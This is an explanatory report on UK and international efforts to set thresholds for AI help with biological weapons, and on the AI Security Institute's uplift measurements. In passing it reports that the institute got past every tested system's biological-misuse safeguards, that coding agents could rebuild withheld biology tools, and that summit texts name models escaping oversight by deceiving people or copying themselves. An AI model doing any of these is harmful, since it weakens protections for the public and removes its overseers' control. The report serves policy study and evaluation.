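# The UK government, the AI Security Institute and international thresholds for AI and biological weapons

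## What is an AI-bio threshold, and what did the UK say about one in 2023?

An AI-bio threshold is a stated point at which an AI model's help with biological weapons is considered too dangerous for its developer to build or release the model without further protection. A company, a regulator or a group of governments can set the threshold as a level of risk or a particular ability. Diplomats took up the subject in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit dealt with frontier AI, which meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day and, in the UK's usage, some narrower models with dangerous abilities.

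Naming a risk, measuring what a model does, and agreeing on a result that should stop its release are separate steps. In the autumn of 2023, the UK named the biological risk from AI and set up a body to test models, but left companies to decide which results should stop a release.

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. A chatbot helps mainly with the knowledge. It can explain published science at whatever level the user needs and suggest why an experiment went wrong, but it cannot supply materials. It is harder to tell how far a chatbot can replace tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing laboratory work, and much of the later testing has examined this question. Biological design tools are narrower models than chatbots. They are trained on data such as protein structures and mostly serve people who already have scientific training.

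The measure that matters for security is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. If a novice would have got just as far with a search engine, the model has given no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, so a model's high score on a biology exam is not enough.

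### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have long used such thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

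For biology, Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using its model's instructions. A rule against releasing any model that increases the risk by more than that would be a risk threshold. The figure is only an illustration. The researchers thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

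A capability threshold is cruder and easier to check. It is a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through acquiring a biological weapon. A developer whose model has that ability must add safeguards, such as trained refusals and monitoring, before going further. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

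The weakness is that the same ability can carry very different risks, depending largely on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that the company (or better, a regulator) first choose the acceptable level of harm, then map the ways a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would pass the limit. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was.

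A red line is a stricter threshold that governments agree nobody may cross, whereas a developer who reaches a capability threshold may proceed once the safeguards are in place. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, describes red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, includes a biological example: AI systems must, by design, refuse every request for help with making a biological weapon, including requests from users who try to trick them.

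A strict threshold can still be imprecise. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Whether a system crosses that line depends on what "substantially" means.

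The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, along with the means to deliver them as weapons. It sets no limit on AI models, so a state could comply fully without taking a position on what a chatbot may explain to its users.

### The papers of October 2023

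The UK government published its main pre-summit papers on 25, 26 and 27 October 2023, but none of them was government policy.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, has the fullest treatment of biology. The government wrote that frontier models could give users tailored scientific knowledge and instructions for laboratory work, and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. It called the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security "still limited", with significant barriers remaining for novel laboratory work, but thought near-future models might lower some of those barriers. Experts disagreed about the size of the risk. The government also said it was unclear whether the models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did "not yet control for this".

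That admission is the most important point in the chapter because, without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold defined by uplift. The UK was about to host a summit without the measurement that a biological threshold would need.

The paper treats narrow AI a little awkwardly. The government excluded such systems from its scope, giving the protein-structure model AlphaFold as an example, but discussed them in the passage on biology because they were hard to leave out. Biological design tools could already generate new proteins with simple functions. Their developers often released them openly, which made safeguards difficult, and a general-purpose model might make them easier for other people to use.

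The UK government's companion assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence and came with a scale that gave its probability terms numerical meanings. Its firmest judgement about physical attacks was that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (95–100%) continue to impede sophisticated ones to 2025. The government put no probability on the biological risk itself. It wrote that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks, that companies' safeguards varied in effectiveness, and that the other barriers, including equipment and tacit knowledge, had been falling. It expected digital threats such as cyberattacks and fraud to be more likely and to do more damage over the period.

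The Government Office for Science, which brings scientific evidence to ministers, drew on more than 50 experts to set out five scenarios for 2030 in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). In the one scenario that mentions biological weapons, open-source developers release highly capable autonomous agents, and intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons with them. The office stated that the scenarios are not predictions, so this one is evidence that officials took the possibility seriously, but not of how likely they thought it was.

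The same office said that universally agreed metrics for dangerous characteristics "do not yet exist" and would be helpful. It had listed characteristics such as autonomy, self-improvement and the ability to evade shutdown, but not skill in biology, so the remark was not directly about biological thresholds.

Thresholds arrive with the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of safety practices for a very small number of leading developers. The government stressed that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination. What the menu offers on thresholds is demanding all the same:

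- State in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, and consult outsiders, including governments, in deciding it.
- Turn that level into specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had met it.
- Commit beforehand to particular protections at each threshold, then reassess the risk that remains.
- Prepare to pause training or reduce access if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready.
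- Inform the relevant government authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment.

The government also proposed setting buffer thresholds low, so that a company would have to act before its model came near the most worrying level. It conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any set of tests to catch every identified risk reliably, and advised companies to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well.

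The government's examples of thresholds concern cyberattacks and fraud. Help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons is listed in a different chapter, on model evaluations, among the dangerous capabilities for companies to test. So the UK encouraged companies to measure biological capability and set their own thresholds, but offered no biological threshold itself, even as an illustration. It also used the term "risk thresholds" loosely, tying them to a model's dangerous capabilities, which makes them something between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

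Outside researchers soon pointed out the gap in the UK's guidance. Koessler and colleagues noted that it was only high-level on risk thresholds, and argued that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define them. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, compared the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic with the UK guidance and made verifiable risk thresholds one of its top recommendations. The problem persisted in 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often rested on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Two observers with the same information could easily disagree about those words, which the UK had hoped to rule out.

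### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit's joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), came out on 1 November. It lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The diplomatic achievement was getting the United States and China to endorse the same document about dangerous AI, though doing so probably made the text less detailed.

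The text mentions biotechnology once, where the signatories say they are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" refers to intentional misuse and to unintended problems of control. The next sentence acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of these models, but doesn't link it to biology in particular. The words "weapon" and "pathogen" do not appear in the text.

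The Declaration has a broader scope than the discussion paper. Besides general-purpose models, it covers "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", where those capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a plain reading, that could include a powerful biological design tool.

The commitments are much weaker than the stated concern, and so general that it would be hard to say what would break them. The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build scientific evidence about them, and develop risk-based policies at home, recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They mentioned "appropriate evaluation metrics" without choosing any. The text does not use the word "threshold" or set a level of biological ability that would trigger action.

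The UK did set up an institution to do the measuring. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and ministers told Parliament after the summit that it would build the public sector's capacity for safety testing and research. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has since compared models with PhD-level experts on biology and chemistry tasks, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes.

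Contemporary criticism of the Declaration was fairly mild and mostly concerned its lack of specifics. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, Amanda Brock of the open-technology body OpenUK called for hard practicalities, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the test would be cooperation on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow". Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, doubted that open-source developers would follow the guidelines. A contributor to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the wording "maybe B+" and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed a more specific document, an executive order requiring AI firms to report the risks their technology could pose.

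The government's defence was that understanding the risks had to come first. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* had described the summit's purpose as building a shared global understanding of frontier risks. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan called the Declaration "an important first step" and the start of a long road, and Sunak said the world's greatest AI powers now agreed that understanding the risks was urgent.

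This argument has considerable merit, but it explains the lack of a number better than the lack of a plan for reaching one. Countries with no common way to measure a danger will struggle to agree on a threshold for it, and the UK government had just acknowledged in its own discussion paper that the uplift evidence was missing. Yet five days before the Declaration, the same government had encouraged companies to set thresholds despite that uncertainty and to refine them as the science improved. The Declaration contains no equivalent task for governments and no date for attempting one. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that the next summit, in South Korea, would produce a consensus on international standards and monitoring. That summit, in May 2024, produced a ministerial statement in which governments said they intended to identify thresholds.

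## What did the UK agree in Seoul, and what became of it?

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories included the United States, France and India. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

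The UK and its partners agreed in Seoul to look for thresholds and to try to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, but they did not agree on a threshold.

### What the ministers wrote about severe risk

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers acknowledged a role, alongside companies, academics and civil society, in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They listed criteria an assessor might consider, including the model's capabilities and limitations, how well its safeguards resist attack, how people might misuse it, and its reach. A threshold based on these criteria is closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold. Two models equally capable in virology could fall on opposite sides of it if anyone could download one while the developer monitored use of the other.

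Paragraph 1.3 turns to capabilities and contains the sentence on weapons. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in "advancing" a chemical or biological weapon at any of four steps: development, production, acquisition or use. They also included the weapon's "means of delivery". The wording repays a slow reading:

- "Meaningfully assist" seems to exclude trivial help, such as repeating what a search engine would have found. In effect it asks for uplift, but the ministers gave no amount and no comparison group. It has the same weakness as "substantially increase" in the IDAIS statement.
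- "Non-state actors" covers terrorist groups and lone individuals. A government's own weapons programme is outside the sentence, though in the same paragraph the ministers reaffirmed the conventions that ban such programmes. They also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.
- Development, production, acquisition and use are alternatives. A model that helped a group obtain a dangerous agent could qualify even if it were useless for growing one, and "advancing" suggests that the group need not succeed.
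- "Means of delivery" brings in the equipment for spreading an agent, which is a separate technical problem from making it.
- "Without appropriate mitigations" comes from the sentence before, and it matters most for policy. The ministers were asking how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards were missing or inadequate. A company could still release a model with the capability if it protected the model well enough, so this is not a red line. The ministers left open who would judge whether the protection was appropriate.

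The sentence does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. Under paragraph 1.4, severe risks could also come from a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The promise comes near the end, in paragraph W3, where the signatories "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Even if they had fully succeeded, they would have produced only proposals. The ministers did not name anyone to draft them or set out what a government should do about a model that crossed a threshold.

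### How the UK described it

The UK government described the agreement in firmer terms than the signed text. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its press release from the same day, described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the signed text never calls the thresholds shared. Further down, the press release accurately describes the plan as an ambition to develop proposals. But Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, went beyond that by saying governments would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

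Ministers then told the UK Parliament that "Countries agreed to set thresholds", without mentioning the ambition or the proposals. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had a headline about 27 nations setting red lines, although the reporter noted that the statement lacked specificity. Some of this exaggeration is normal for summit announcements. But the signatories had planned only the research to identify thresholds, and setting them is a political decision.

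### What the companies promised

Companies made more concrete promises. On 21 May, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would also explain how the company chose those thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. The company would monitor how close its models were to crossing the thresholds. If it could not keep the risks below them, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The ministers' statement sets no equivalent consequence for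 crossing a threshold.

The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", its home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the 16 companies had its headquarters in the UK, so the UK, which had pushed hardest for thresholds, had no formal claim to be consulted as a home government. The commitments also leave the choice of severe risks to the companies and do not mention biological weapons.

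The companies agreed in Seoul that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments are party to. If governments had later agreed a biological threshold, the companies would have had a strong reason to adopt it.

Participants at a later workshop observed that developers often set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the organisers' account. But companies did not agree on how much risk is too much, as the low scores for risk tolerance in 2025 showed. The Seoul promises were also voluntary, which left the government few ways to enforce them. When an MP asked in July 2025 how it would make companies honour them, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers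 (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

### From Seoul to Paris

After the Seoul summit, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran a public consultation on thresholds in the late summer of 2024 and then an expert survey. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's results. Of 379 experts invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose any breach. They did not agree on what else a company should do after a breach, and a threshold without an agreed response is little more than a reporting rule. The researchers also warned that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

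The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a new group of government testing bodies, took up the subject in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The EU's AI Office worked with the UK to coordinate a statement on risk assessment, according to the European Commission. The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) gives "tolerance levels or thresholds" as an example of criteria against which to estimate risk. It proposes no thresholds and leaves each member free to assess risks and weigh them against benefits in its own way.

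The nearest thing to a follow-up was a two-hour session that the UK institute and the OECD held on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. It was an official side event at a campus in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition that governments had agreed in Seoul. The speakers were Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technical officer, and people from the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta, research groups and the nuclear and aviation fields. The session was a panel discussion rather than a negotiation, and it ended with open questions, including which evaluation methods to use for each type of threshold and "what actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed".

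There is no sign in the published record that any government proposed thresholds before or during the Paris summit. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but the leaders' text contained none.

That text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), does not mention thresholds, weapons or biology. Its priorities are access to AI, openness, jobs, energy and development. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they leave out the plan in paragraph W3. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had both signed up to that plan nine months earlier.

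The Paris summit's organisers seem to have had little interest in the subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had hoped after Bletchley for concrete governance steps, attended the summit. He wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks off site, in hotels. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, said the summit had ignored the Seoul promises on thresholds "entirely".

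### Why the UK did not sign

China, France and India signed the Paris statement, but the UK and the United States did not. A UK spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration and said the decision was about "our own national interest".

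The government kept giving this explanation. In March, Clark told Parliament that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but could not agree on every part. In July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the spokesperson's reasons almost word for word in a letter replying to a member of the House of Lords. Both ministers said that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity.

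None of these three explanations mentions thresholds or biological weapons, or specifies the wording that the UK wanted and failed to get. They therefore do not establish that the UK refused because Paris had dropped the Seoul plan, although the timing and the complaint about national security are consistent with that.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal to sign put the UK's "hard-won credibility" on AI safety at risk. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision, citing the industry's need for energy and the chance to work closely with American partners. The Law Gazette judged that the UK and the United States had declined to sign for apparently opposite reasons, with the UK finding the text too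 weak. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

What the UK signed a year later makes its explanation harder to accept in full.

### New Delhi and the network of institutes

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the UK, the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration's passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks (AI Impact Summit, 2026). It contains no threshold, red line or reference to biological weapons.

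The UK had declined to sign the Paris text because it was too thin on governance and national security, but it signed the New Delhi text, which was no better. It may have had other objections in Paris that it chose not to publish, or it may have decided that staying outside was achieving little. Either way, it no longer treated the omission of these subjects from a summit text as a reason not to sign.

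The network of institutes did not revive the thresholds either. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK had renamed its own institute days after the Paris summit. The UK also became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, concern method: evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and make their work reproducible.

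This is useful preparation for a common threshold, but much remains unresolved. The network's members had not settled, for example, whether evaluations should use risk models, which are explicit accounts of how a measured ability could lead to harm. They were also unsure how much evaluators should share when publishing a method might help others reproduce a dangerous capability, a particular problem for biological tests.

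### Should governments have common thresholds?

During the Seoul summit, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said it was "vital to get international agreement" on the point at which AI development becomes unacceptably dangerous to the public, Computer Weekly reported. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that severe risks are likely to cross borders, and that countries racing each other may neglect safety if they have no agreed limits. He also argues that no leading nation wants non-state actors to turn powerful models against it. His examples are attacks on infrastructure and large-scale fraud, but the argument applies at least as well to a terrorist group seeking a pathogen.

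Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation in New Delhi, is the bluntest opponent. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said there, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

Ó hÉigeartaigh had answered a similar position after Vance's speech in Paris. He proposed moving security risks from the broad summits to a separate process limited to the most advanced models. Washington might accept this more easily because it would not require burdensome rules across society. The American signature in Seoul is weak evidence of Washington's current willingness, since it came from the previous administration. The endorsement in New Delhi is better evidence. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reads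 it as a hint that the United States may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

A voluntary threshold would address part of Kratsios's objection, because each country could apply it through its own institutions, but it would also be easy to abandon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) that he wants governments to build "binding legal commitments" on the voluntary ones. The current American position rules out binding commitments.

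A different objection is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough. Some of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed doubted for this reason that thresholds were the right tool. Others worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold. Speakers at the Palaiseau session pointed to the lack of past incidents and the difficulty of predicting what a general-purpose system will do. The reply was that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a fair argument for starting early, but the risk still has to be measured. The worry about companies is at least as strong a reason not to leave thresholds to them as it is not to have thresholds.

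The UK has not settled on a threshold at home either. Twycross wrote in 2025 that British AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps, the first of which was "Define the harms and acceptable risks". If the government waits for a global approach before legislating, it will have no domestic threshold to offer as a model.

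Any wider agreement will also depend on the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026) makes the same argument about the UK's hopes for its G20 presidency in *How the UK should push for safer AI*. Both governments endorsed the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi, neither of which mentions biological weapons. The Seoul text does mention them, and the United States signed it but China did not.

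## What has the AI Security Institute measured, and did its renaming change the work?

While governments failed to agree on a threshold, the UK's AI Security Institute was building the tests that a threshold would need. It has also run several studies that include the comparison with web search that the government found missing in October 2023, but it has published few figures from them. Most of its public results are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of work on more than 30 AI systems, the newest from October 2025.

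### Exams, protocols and troubleshooting

The institute's simplest test is an exam, for which it wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with relevant PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the institute used these scores as the expert baseline. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below the biology baseline. A model first beat it in early 2024. By 2025 the best models were 60% above it, and their chemistry results were catching up.

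Those percentages are relative to the experts' score, so a model 60% above a baseline of 38% gets about 61% of the marks.

The institute tests whether a model can guide someone else through an experiment by using a method that *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, calls a proxy for a study with human participants. The model has to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) that would take an expert several hours to write. A second AI model marks it from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by specialists. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below, and the grader stops at the first level the protocol fails. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work. The institute calls any protocol that scores 5 or more feasible.

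The published example is the harmless task of engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without spreading the new gene through pollen. The grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. But when human experts re-marked a small sample of "feasible" answers from the models tested, they lowered the score of more than 70%. Many of those protocols had used a generic carrier for the new gene where the rubric required a named one, and Pencharz and colleagues were not sure the requirement mattered. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how strict the rubric should be, but it still makes it difficult to base a threshold on the score.

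For the Trends Report, the institute tested models on tasks of this type involving dual-use procedures, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then tried some of these protocols in a wet lab and found that they could work, which is much better evidence of feasibility than the grader's mark.

The institute also asked models what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outperformed them in mid-2024. By late 2025, every frontier model the institute was testing did, and the best scored almost 90% higher. Some questions came with photographs, because a novice may not know how to describe a contaminated dish. Models did worse on those questions than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when they overtook the experts.

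Models did less well with plasmids, which are rings of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. With search tools and specialist software, they could find the right sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them. But they struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, sometimes joining the pieces in the wrong order. The institute thought their help might still cut the work from weeks to days. That would be a large gain for someone able to spot the mistakes, but probably much less useful to anyone else.

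Safeguards against biological misuse have improved, but by late 2025 the AI Security Institute had got past those of every system it had tested. Its paper *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that one promising protection for freely downloadable biology models may not last.

### What "4.7 times the odds" means

The institute's most important figure for thresholds comes from a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, the production of infectious virus from genetic material. Some used frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

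This is uplift in the proper sense, but the figure is easy to misread. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported it as "almost five times more likely" and linked it to a wet lab. The participants' task was to write a plan, and the figure compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not likelihood.

The Trends Report does not give the success rate of either group, so the starting rates below are assumptions. If 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.522, and dividing that by 1.522 gives a success rate of about 34%. If only 1% succeed, the new rate is about 4.5%. For any starting rate *p*, the new rate is 4.7*p* / (1 + 3.7*p*).

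| Assumed success rate with the internet alone | Rate at 4.7 times the odds | Rate across the interval (2.8 to 7.9) | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% | 3 to 4 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 24 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 32 |

If governments defined "meaningfully assist", the phrase from Seoul, as enabling one novice in five to write a feasible protocol, the result would depend on how many novices could write one without the model. With the same measured uplift, the model would be far above the threshold if 10% could and far below it if only 1% could. If governments instead set the threshold at a tripling of the odds, the central estimate would exceed it in both cases, but the lower end of the interval would not. In the 1% case, the central estimate would exceed the threshold even though more than 95% of novices would still fail with the model's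 help.

Experiments can't settle which of those definitions to use. Somebody has to decide which task matters, whose success counts, and how large an increase in success is too much. An extra three or four successes per hundred could be worse than an extra 24 if far more people with bad intentions had access to the model. A feasible plan is only one step towards a weapon, so 34% is nowhere near the probability of an attack.

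The choice of novices is open to question. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training. If a model helps such people before it helps novices, a threshold based on novices will be triggered late.

### Does the help survive contact with a laboratory?

The institute reports that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The published evidence is thin because it includes no success rate and no comparison with novices who had only the internet. Motivation may also explain the link between use and success, since the keenest participants may have used the model more.

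The best public test was run outside government. METR (2026) describes a trial in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone during eight weeks of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the stages of recovering a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference well within chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without.

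The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of accuracy, not odds, so it is not directly comparable with the institute's 4.7, but both studies found a large advantage on written work. The paper also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could.

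*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' transcripts and found that the models of 2025 frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The lack of uplift in the trial therefore doesn't show that the need for tacit knowledge protects everyone, and it is weak reassurance about current models. Only another trial could show whether better advice is enough for a novice to complete the work.

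The institute warns that results from controlled tasks may not carry over to real conditions. It also thinks it may be underestimating the models, because it often cannot train them further and does not give them as much computing power as it could. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, devotes a review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), to the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

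### Newer results

In October 2026 the institute published a different type of biology test, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, could rebuild specialised biological AI tools. Each agent worked on an isolated computer with no internet access and received training data, a limited description of the tool, and a fixed amount of time and computing power. The researchers then scored the rebuilt tool on data it had not been trained on.

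*ReproBAIT* tested agents on three tools: ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences for a given protein structure; RFdiffusion3, which generates molecular structures atom by atom; and a molecular design tool that its developer has not released openly. The agents did well on some of the tools but had limited success with a highly complex one. *ReproBAIT* reports moderate evidence that the agents had memorised material about the tools during training, but does not establish how much this contributed to their performance.

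The result matters because some developers withhold details of a powerful tool to keep it from people who might misuse it. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that an agent that can reconstruct the tool from limited public information may undermine that protection. A threshold that covered only the release of biological design tools would miss tools rebuilt this way. Still, the scores measure how well the software performs, which is far from showing that anyone could make something with it.

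The AI Security Institute's Trends Report identifies no models or companies and leaves out details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. This is sensible for security, but it means another government cannot use the report to check which models would be above a given threshold. The institute has published cyber results for a named model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but readers have to look elsewhere for biology results on a current named model. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that worked with the institute on the coding-agent study, has published one such assessment. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no "distinct step change".

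### Whose thresholds?

The institute says it assesses models "relative to labs' own risk thresholds", meaning the thresholds companies promised in Seoul to set. It does not appear to have published its own threshold for biological risk.

The AI Security Institute uses the expert baseline only for comparison, not as a threshold. Models passed it in biology in early 2024, and this triggered no automatic response. A score of 5 on a protocol shows that the instructions could work, but does not establish whether a company should withhold the model. Officials may have a private threshold, since the institute's *Our Research Agenda* leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. But companies and other countries could not adopt that threshold without seeing it.

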